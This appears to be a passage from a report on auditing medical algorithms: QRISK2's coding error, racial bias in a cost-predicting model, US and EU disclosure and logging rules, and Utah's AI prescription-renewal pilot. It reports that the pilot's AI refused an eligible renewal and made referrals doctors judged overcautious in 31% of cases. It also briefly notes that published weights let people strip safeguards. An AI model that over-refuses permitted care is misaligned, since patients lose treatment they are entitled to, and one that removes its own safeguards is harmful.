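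A log would expose the first error if it recorded the diabetes value that the formula received. A doctor or nurse who saw "type 2 diabetes: no" next to a chart that lists type 2 diabetes would spot the mistake without knowing the formula. A log that only pointed to the chart would not reveal the error, because the chart was correct.

The log entry should be in words. In the published code, 0 means "non-smoker" in the smoking field and "no" in the diabetes field. Neither field has a value for "unknown", although the ethnicity field does. If the software fails to recognise a code in the chart and enters 0, the log would look like a healthy patient's. Numbers can also change meaning between programs. In ClinRisk's code, 1 in the smoking field means "ex-smoker", but in *R package “QRISK3”* (2020), an unofficial version for researchers, it means "non-smoker". A good log would therefore keep the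 original code from the chart, the software's translation of it, and the version of the translation table.

### Cleaning up without the old inputs

Snapshots of the inputs would also have made the 2016 reviews easier. TPP's reports gave each patient a new score based on their latest data. Geddes pointed out in a letter that a new score could differ from the old one because of the mapping error, or because the patient had since grown older, developed a new condition or started treatment.

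The hardest cases were patients already on statins whose new score was below 10%. They might never have needed the drug, or the drug might have lowered their cholesterol and therefore their score. Geddes passed on advice that doctors should tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. Patients could then stay on the statin, or stop and have their risk checked every year. With a saved copy of the inputs from the day of the original score, a practice could have corrected the one wrong entry and recalculated.

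Grant Ingrams, a GP leader, told Pulse that doctors would have to work out whether they "would have made a different decision at the time". This is the first audit question, and doctors cannot answer it from current data. NHS England wanted practices to start with untreated patients whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, along with those who had a condition that called for a statin whatever their score.

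### What the open code was good for

The public code covered only the calculation. The faulty translation was in SystmOne, so outsiders who studied the public code could not see it.

The usual test of a copied formula would not have found the error either. In its licence, ClinRisk tells users to check that their copy gives the same results as the original, and warns of people "getting the inputs wrong". The developers of the R package tested their copy thoroughly, using made-up patients who differed by one risk factor at a time, and its scores matched the original's exactly. SystmOne's calculator would probably have passed the same test, because it worked when someone typed in the values.

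A GP could run a better test without an engineer by typing the facts from real patients' records into the public website and comparing each result with SystmOne's automatic score. If the fault affected 2% of scores, a GP who checked 20 patients would have about a one-in-three chance of including an affected one, and would need to check about 150 for a 95% chance. Both scores would also have to use the same year's version of the formula, since ClinRisk updated it annually.

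Openness was more useful once people knew about the problem. The MHRA could direct GPs to the website, which gave correct scores throughout. However, ClinRisk left the map that turns a postcode into a deprivation score, one of the inputs, out of the open release, as an email reproduced in Bramley's *QRISK* explains. Anyone recalculating an old result from a log would therefore need the log to contain the deprivation score as well as the postcode.

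Outsiders have also used the published formula to test how well it works. A Manchester team applied QRISK3 to the records of 3.6 million patients at 392 practices. The team found that a predicted risk of 10% could mean a true risk of 7.2% to 13.7%, depending on the practice, according to Pulse's *Risk models for cardiovascular disease could be misleading, finds study* (2019). That is a serious limitation for a score with a 10% treatment threshold. But the team needed millions of patient records as well as the formula to find it.

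The error has made at least one supplier wary of building QRISK3 into GP record systems. Ardens' *QRISK3 calculator* cites it as an example of the risks, which it weighs against the convenience for doctors. Typing values into a website avoids translation errors, but it takes longer and people make typing mistakes.

### Finding racial bias without reading the model

The best-known audit of a medical algorithm relied on different materials. American health systems use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with chronic illnesses specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Such tools cover more than 200 million people, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

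Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial product. They had its input data, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, and they knew what the developers had trained it to predict. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's future care, and the health systems treated that cost as a measure of need. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and her care costs $7,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly would rank the second woman as needing less help. Black patients were underrated in this way more often because they had less access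 to care. The researchers calculated that fixing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers could find the disparity from the scores and the health records, without reading the model's coefficients. To explain it, they also had to know that the model was trained to predict cost, which a developer can state in one line of documentation. The coefficients alone could even have reassured a reviewer, since they might have been excellent for predicting cost. Epic's original sepsis model had a comparable fault because it learned to predict when clinicians would act.

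A clinician reviewing one Black patient's low score would probably have found it plausible. The bias appeared only when the researchers pooled patients and compared them by race, so a log needs a lawful way to link scores to characteristics such as race. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The gap may be larger or smaller in other products, but any that use cost as a proxy for illness would run the same risk.

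### What open weights add for a language model

For a language model, the closest equivalent to QRISK's published formula is a release of the weights. For example, anyone who accepts the licence can download MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, and run it on their own machines.

Published weights make it possible to test a model on confidential records. Chen and colleagues, who measured how often AI systems reach correct diagnoses through unsafe decisions, could use the Boston hospital's data only with models they ran themselves. They tested the 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma on those records, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which they could reach only through an outside service. They also left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro because they accessed it through an outside service, even though its weights are public.

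A hospital with the weights can also keep a fixed version of the model. At two bytes per weight, the 27-billion-weight MedGemma model takes up about 54 gigabytes, which a hospital can store for as long as complaints might arise. To replay a decision years later, it would also need the prompt, the settings and any passages the system retrieved, because the weights contain none of these. A flawed search of the notes could cause errors in MedGemma's output, just as the faulty translation did in QRISK2's, and the published weights would be as little help in finding the fault as QRISK2's published code was.

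Researchers can also record the numbers the model computes at each stage as it reads a case, and look for a pattern that appears whenever a note mentions diabetes. If they suppress that pattern and the advice changes, they have some evidence that the advice depended on the diabetes. The evidence is imperfect because the pattern may also carry other information.

A clinician still can't find the reason for a decision by reading MedGemma's weights. QRISK3's code has a labelled line with a number for type 2 diabetes, and a doctor can ask whether that number is sensible. MedGemma has no such line. It turns the words "type 2 diabetes" into long lists of numbers and mixes them with the rest of the note through dozens of layers, using weights that also help to process a note about a broken wrist.

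### The arguments for and against full disclosure

The best argument for full transparency is that people other than the developer should be able to find faults. Patients bear the harm, and doctors may have little choice about the software they use. William Beeby, another GP leader, told Pulse that QRISK2 was "the tool we've been told to use". A developer has commercial reasons not to search thoroughly for errors, and may go out of business or withdraw the model. Outside researchers can test a published model on patients and with methods that the developer did not consider.

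QRISK2's code was public during the years the error lasted, but the faulty part, TPP's translation table, was not. If TPP had published the table, a specialist in clinical codes could have compared it with the definitions in QRISK2 and perhaps found the missing codes. Supporters of transparency can reasonably conclude that disclosure should cover the whole path from the chart to the score. It is less clear whether anyone would have looked, because publishing software lets people check it but doesn't fund the work.

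Companies object that they would stop investing in models if competitors could copy them for free. ClinRisk published its formula and still sold licences for its software kits, but a language model's weights can be most of what its developer has to sell. Publishing weights also raises security concerns. Someone who has them can search in private for wording that produces dangerous advice, or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

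Publishing a model's weights can also put patients' privacy at risk. QRISK3 has about a hundred coefficients, fitted to data from millions of patients, and they reveal nothing about any individual. But a language model trained on clinical notes could memorise passages and repeat them, so releasing its weights might expose patients without their consent. Full input logs are even more sensitive, and no hospital could publish them.

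These are good reasons not to publish everything to everyone, but they are weaker reasons not to show the same material in confidence to a regulator or an independent tester. Pulse reported that in 2016 the MHRA and HSCIC helped TPP create new code mappings, and that an outside check confirmed the calculator before it went back into use. TPP did not have to publish SystmOne's code for this. However, confidential inspection requires the public to trust the inspectors, and someone has to decide to inspect. In this case, the inspection happened only after TPP itself had reported the problem.

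### Which disclosure answers which question

A clinician auditing one score would learn more from the snapshot of its inputs than from the published code. The table shows which audit question each kind of disclosure helps answer in these cases.

| Disclosure | Audit question it helps to answer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs one patient's score was based on, in words | Whether the system received the right information (was the diabetes missing?) | A clinician with the chart |
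| The score, with the guideline's threshold | Whether the advice was acceptable on what was known | A clinician |
| The translation table from chart codes to inputs | Whether the error recurs, and in which patients | A specialist in clinical codes |
| Pooled scores linked to patients' later health | Whether the error recurs in one group, such as Black patients | An analyst |
| A statement of what the model predicts | Whether the output depended on the right things (cost or illness?) | A clinician |
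| The QRISK formula | Whether the output depended on the right things, and to what degree | A statistician, or a clinician through the website |
| MedGemma's weights | Whether the output depended on the right things, through reruns with altered cases | An engineer |

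## Rules on model documentation and automatic logs

QRISK2's developers chose to publish their formula, but the law can compel disclosure. Since January 2025 a US rule has required suppliers of health record software to describe their predictive models, but the government is withdrawing it from 28 December 2026. The European Union's AI Act will require many medical AI systems to keep automatic logs, though most will not have to comply before August 2028. A clinician auditing one decision would want both the model's description and the log.

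### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets certification standards for electronic health record software. Developers can sell uncertified software, but the National Law Review notes that providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

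ONC (2024) published HTI-1, its rule on predictive models, in January 2024. The rule required certified software to support 31 "source attributes" for tools that had learned from data, such as sepsis alerts. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), each attribute is a plain-language fact about the model that users can reach through a direct display, a drill-down menu or a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the attributes to a nutrition label.

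The attributes fall into nine groups. The examples in the table are for an imaginary program that recommends doses of a blood thinner.

| Group (number of attributes) | Example | What an auditor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | The developer, who paid for the work, and that the output is a recommended dose | Who had an interest in the product |
| Purpose (4) | Helps hospital doctors choose a dose for adults, without replacing their judgement | Whether the hospital used it for the right patients and staff |
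| Cautions (2) | Unsuitable when kidney function is changing quickly | Whether the developer had warned about patients like this one |
| Development and inputs (4) | Training data from adults of 45 to 110 kg; uses age and sex | Whether the model had learned from similar patients |
| Fairness in development (2) | How the developer looked for bias and reduced it | Which groups the developer had considered |
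| External validation (4) | A university tested it at another hospital | Whether anyone independent had tested it, and on whom |
| Performance (5) | Accuracy in the developer's own data and elsewhere | How many errors to expect |
| Monitoring (4) | Accuracy checks every three months, including on local data | Whether anyone had tested it on this hospital's patients |
| Updates (2) | A new version each year, and a process for correcting faults | Whether the developer had a way to fix a known fault |

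Suppose this program recommends a dose for a woman who weighs 140 kg, and she bleeds. A pharmacist who opens the documentation would see that the training data stopped at 110 kg. The dose might still be right, but the pharmacist would know that nobody had shown the program to be reliable at her weight, and could ask why the ordering screen offered a recommendation at all. The documentation would not show whether the program had received her weight as 140 kg or 14 kg.

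The 31 attributes also had gaps. The supplier of the record software had to provide full descriptions only for the tools it supplied. If a hospital added a model from another company, the software had to provide somewhere to enter the attributes, but nobody had to fill them in. Developers could also mark certain items as unavailable, including all those on external validation. An "unavailable" entry there is still useful to an auditor, since a model with no external validation deserves less trust in a disputed case.

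HTI-1 also required developers to analyse the risks of their predictive tools, take steps to reduce them and publish a summary of how they did so.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule usually called HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14 and revised seven, including the one on decision support. According to the National Law Review, ONC no longer requires software to support the source attributes or let users see or change them, and it dropped developers' risk-management duties for predictive tools.

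The deletion also covers a shorter list of attributes for evidence-based tools, which apply published rules instead of learning from data. According to HIMSS, these attributes include a citation for the rule, its developer and funder, and its release and revision dates. An auditor would miss the citation and dates most, because they show which edition of a guideline the software was applying.

Under the surviving part of the old criterion, certified software must let users give feedback on evidence-based tools and let the hospital export that feedback, along with the tool, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. This is the closest the American certification rules come to requiring a decision log. But the exported record doesn't include clinical inputs, and the requirement doesn't apply to predictive models, where an auditor has more need of a record.

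### The government's reasons

ONC's main reason is that few people used the disclosures. According to the National Law Review, developers told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the change, reports that ONC also thought compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The law firm Reed Smith says the proposal fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

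The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole, not just its decision-support changes, will save $1.55 billion. According to Legal 500, the government expects developers to invest the money in new technology rather than lower their prices.

When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it also argued that there was no public evidence that the disclosures had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to drop a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the requirement had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital that decides against buying a poor product has little reason to publicize its decision.

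Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because the agency does not review exempt decision-support software before sale and its advice on what that software should disclose is not binding.

### Hospital committees as the real readers

The American Hospital Association objected to the proposal in its *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026). Its members had described the attributes as one of the few transparency standards that helped them decide which AI tools to buy and how to introduce them. The association also called the "black box" nature of algorithms a main barrier to adoption. If that is right, removing the disclosures could slow the AI adoption that the government wants to encourage.

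The Minnesota Department of Health likewise warned that providers might be unable to evaluate tools properly without facts such as the demographics of the training data. WEDI, a health technology industry group, also opposed the change, according to TechTarget. The American College of Physicians (2026) was open to revising the requirements, but wanted a replacement that would require more where the risk was higher and hold developers accountable.

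These objections mostly concern a different reader from the one ONC had in mind. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside, but argues that they were meant for the hospital staff who buy, govern and check AI systems. A committee could ask for them before a tool went live and later compare the developer's claims with the results. This use was part of the original plan. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from an association of health information managers, describes the attributes as help for organisations judging whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe.

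An auditor's needs are more like a committee's than a night-shift doctor's. Someone investigating a death may need the list of excluded patients even if nobody had opened it in the previous year. Low use at the bedside is a good reason to keep the documentation off the ordering screen, but it should still be produced.

Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and require a new copy with every model update. They should also keep the old copies for audit, because a reviewer needs the description of the version that made the decision. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports complaints from hospitals and clinicians that the change shifts the work of vetting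 AI to them. It also reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though perhaps without new transparency requirements.

The attributes may not disappear immediately, since developers have already written them. WEDI feared that HTI-5 as a whole would lead developers to drop older features gradually as they redesigned their products.

Records of reviewers' decisions can contain information that model documentation does not. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not, which nobody could have calculated from a description of the model. This figure is not an error rate, because the software may have referred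 some of those requests to clinicians when it was unsure.

### Which medical software the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software can fall into this class in two ways.

Most clinical AI that counts as high-risk does so because it is a medical device. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a program that recommends doses would normally be high-risk. A program that a hospital builds for its own use may not be, because device law generally lets hospitals make such software without an outside assessment.

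The second way is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, evaluating whether people qualify for public health services, and setting health insurance prices.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most systems already on sale when the duties start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so a hospital could run an older dosing program for years without the logs the Act requires.

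Medical devices may never come fully under these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to another part of the Act, where the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. The Commission could then write similar requirements into device law. The move would simplify work for device makers, who complain of having to satisfy two overlapping laws. For auditors, it would replace a definite duty to log with one that the Commission might not adopt. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

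### What the Act requires a log to record

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the developer to monitor it after sale;
- helping the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, to monitor its operation.

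The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. The article has no such list for medical systems, though one might include the clinical values, their times and the clinician who accepted the output.

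A developer could therefore argue that a dosing program needs to log only start times, version numbers and error messages. A regulator could reply that an out-of-date laboratory result is a situation that may present a risk, and that nobody could identify it from error messages. The regulator's argument is stronger, but a hospital buying software would be wise not to rely on it.

The developer and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on sale. If a patient complained after eight months, the documentation would still exist, but the log of the decision might have been lawfully deleted. A hospital could argue that six months is too short for decisions about a drug that can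 cause lasting harm, but data protection law might limit how long it can keep the logs.

Regulators can demand the developer's logs, but the Act gives no such right to an outside clinician reviewing a case. If the developer runs the program on its own servers, the hospital may need a contract that lets its reviewers see the records.

### Interpretable outputs and human oversight

Article 13 is the Act's counterpart to the source attributes. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. That explanation could matter a great deal to a clinician, who would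 otherwise need an engineer to interpret a log full of unexplained codes.

Article 14 requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. In a hospital, that might mean showing the age of a laboratory result beside the recommended dose. The article does not require the hospital to keep a copy of the screen.

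Neither article requires an explanation of how the model reached each output. The instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which allows for systems that lack this ability. The lack of a requirement may matter little, since heat maps did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

### The right to an explanation

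Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that an organisation makes using a high-risk system. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and most medical devices are high-risk because they fall under EU product safety law instead. A patient whom emergency department triage software ranked as non-urgent could therefore ask for an explanation, but one who bled after a dosing program recommended the wrong dose generally could not. The EU's data protection law has a related right for decisions based solely on automated processing, but it would probably not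 help if a doctor had approved the dose.

Even where Article 86 applies, it is a poor substitute for a log. The hospital has to explain the AI's role in the decision but does not have to hand over the inputs, and it would struggle to explain that role accurately if it had not kept them.

### The logging standard

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. It is meant to make logs useful for monitoring, audit and long-term oversight while addressing privacy and security.

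The standard was still a final draft in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). At this stage, national standards bodies vote on whether to publish. The German standards body, DIN, labels the document a 2026 standard on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), while CEN-CENELEC lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. A related European draft, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier public enquiry stage in June 2026.

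Either document could make logs from different companies easier to read and compare. But ISO/IEC 24970 covers all kinds of AI systems, so it is unlikely to require logs to record when a nurse drew a blood sample. Hospitals would still need a medical format, such as MedLog with a time attached to each value.

### The enoxaparin case under both rules

In the invented enoxaparin case, a program based the dose on the previous day's creatinine, 25 minutes before a much worse result reached the chart. The table compares what the pharmacist reviewing the case would receive under each set of rules if those rules applied in full.

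| What the pharmacist needs to know | HTI-1 source attributes | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which creatinine value the program used | No | Only if the developer decides that Article 12 requires it |
| When the newer result reached the chart | No | Not expressly, though the laboratory's own system should show it |
| Which version of the program ran | No; they describe a version but don't show when it was in use | Probably, because the log must help to identify modifications |
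| Whether the program suits a patient whose kidney function is changing | Yes, if the developer disclosed this limit | Yes, if the developer knew of the risk and put it in the instructions |
| What the doctor saw on the screen | No | No express requirement |
| Whether other patients received doses based on old results | No; they give only general performance figures | Perhaps, if the logs hold the inputs and someone pools them in time |

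The pharmacist could not judge the case from the source attributes alone. The caution about changing kidney function would help only someone who already knew that the man's creatinine had doubled and when the hospital found out.

A log kept under the AI Act might settle the matter, but a developer could plausibly comply without recording the creatinine value. The Act is more useful if the laboratory filed the new result ten minutes before the recommendation and the program still used the old one. A hospital must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant to the system's purpose, so if its data feed refreshed only once an hour, much of the responsibility could lie with the hospital rather than the developer.

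All of this assumes the program learned from data. A program that only applied the formula and cut-off from the drug's label would probably not count as AI under the Act, and HTI-1 would have required only the shorter list of attributes for it.

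## Prescription renewals in Utah: doctors reviewing an AI that acts alone

Utah is testing an AI system that is meant to renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each one. The state announced the program in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions and connects patients to doctors by video. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company.

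In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve each of the AI's prescription renewals before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more. Utah does not appear to have announced whether it granted an extension.

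### From request to pharmacy

Under the agreement, a renewal goes through five steps.

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent.
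4. The chatbot confirms how the patient takes the drug, and asks what it is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a doctor.

The AI must hand the renewal to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, if information conflicts, or if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or suggests that the drug is causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal to a doctor, and the prescription must be marked as coming from an AI so that pharmacists know. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, but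 the system refused and transferred the reporter to a video consultation.

### Permitted and excluded drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the exclusions are controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes lisinopril and spironolactone, which can raise potassium, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients on any of these three drugs. The original list also included flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones.

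The memorandum proposed removing flecainide. It also proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban see a doctor after about 90 days for a kidney check, and that chlorthalidone, a diuretic, require a recent blood test. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah later reported removing one drug, presumably flecainide.

### Who reviews the renewals, and when

The agreement sets out three phases of review by licensed doctors.

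| Phase | Decisions that doctors review | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases handed to doctors | Afterwards |

The signed agreement sets the first phase of doctors' review at 250 patients in total, and Michelle Mello of Stanford gives the same figure in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If those patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, only six or seven would be taking one of the five drugs that prevent clots. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Fortune (2026) both reported a stricter first phase, in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so that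 would mean 2,250 reviews.

It is also unclear how many cases doctors will review in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, although the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The state can amend the plan in writing, but no amendment appears to be public.

The reviewers so far have been Doctronic's own doctors. The agreement does not specify who pays them, but it provides no state money and makes the company responsible for monitoring, so Doctronic presumably pays them. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no level that the AI must reach before the next phase.

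Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the logs available for review. Unlike MedLog, the agreement doesn't list the fields to record. It also doesn't set a retention period, and it exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient's own doctor might therefore struggle to get a record of the interview later.

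A renewal can carry the name of a doctor who had no contact with the patient and relied on the AI, and the state has agreed not to discipline doctors for this. An auditor therefore can't treat the doctor's name on a prescription as evidence that the doctor reviewed it, so the log needs to record the reviewer separately.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of approvals and refusals, the number that doctors reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed with the AI. The report also covers complaints and includes redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who falls ill may go to a hospital where no one knows an AI renewed the drug.

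### Objections and changes

In April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the scheme's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it started, and argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that doctors were still approving every renewal.

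That reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, but many of the objections concern what comes after it. The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that human review would become intermittent. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello worries about scope creep, in which a company changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

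The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the scheme was a doctor. The company's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA, which treats software that advises patients directly as a medical device. Utah has since set up a working group with the licensing board.

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the state announced three more health pilots in October, including another AI system for renewing prescriptions, from August AI. Reviews of its renewals will likewise move from before the prescriptions are issued to afterwards.

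### The first five months

The state published results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of those cases. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

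A higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate. Second doctors apparently saw only the disputed cases, and agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of them. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also checked the renewals that the first had approved, they might have objected to some.

These figures come from Doctronic's doctors. The state has started an independent evaluation, but no results appear to be public. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though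 the state thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises a different number, 99.2% agreement with doctors on treatment plans. The number comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that did not test renewals and whose authors include both of the company's founders.

### What 250 reviews without an error would show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not occur in the first 250 cases. If each renewal has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n reviews is:

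(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 250 reviews:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 0.0119, or about 1.2%

Dividing 3 by the number of reviews, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives almost the same answer. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Reviews with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
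|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

An error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 wrong decisions in 20,000 renewals. Some might be harmless, such as an unnecessary vitamin renewal, but others might harm patients. The first row shows roughly what phase one could establish about anti-clotting drugs. Even if doctors found no errors among those seven patients, the AI could still be wrong about a third of the time with these drugs.

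The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- **The reviewed cases resemble later ones.** The first 250 patients chose to try a new online service, and may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms than later users.
- **The cases are independent.** Doctronic says many patients return for a second or third drug. If one patient's kidney disease is missing from the record, all three renewals could be wrong for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than three separate patients.
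- **The system stays the same.** The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the AI to approve more renewals. The earlier reviews might then say little about the cases it newly approves.
- **Reviewers recognise every error.** If automation bias or haste led them to miss half, the limit would double to 2.4%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of decision that doctors counted. If 250 patients each made one request and the AI approved 72%, doctors would have checked 180 approvals, and the limit on the rate of wrongful approvals would be 1.7%. If doctors found one error in all 250 decisions, the limit would rise from 1.2% to 1.9%.

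Phase three would be much worse at detecting rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. The state could improve the odds of catching serious errors by having doctors review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of the rest. The quarterly analysis of cases handed to doctors would miss wrongful approvals because the AI didn't hand those cases over.

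### A renewal of lisinopril

In this invented case, a 64-year-old woman asks for 90 days of lisinopril, which she takes for high blood pressure. She lets Doctronic retrieve her medical records. Her latest potassium result, from 14 months ago, is 4.9 mmol/L, near the top of the normal range. Surescripts shows that she collects the drug regularly. She tells the chatbot that she has no cough or swelling and takes nothing else. The AI approves the renewal. Ten days later, a hospital measures her potassium at 6.5 mmol/L, high enough to endanger her heart.

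A doctor could judge from the log whether the renewal was acceptable given what was known at the time. Doctors commonly check potassium at least once a year in patients on lisinopril, so the test was overdue. Many would have given her 30 days' supply and ordered a blood test, because stopping the drug also has risks. The reviewer should base this judgment on the potassium result of 4.9 and its date, without using the 6.5 result.

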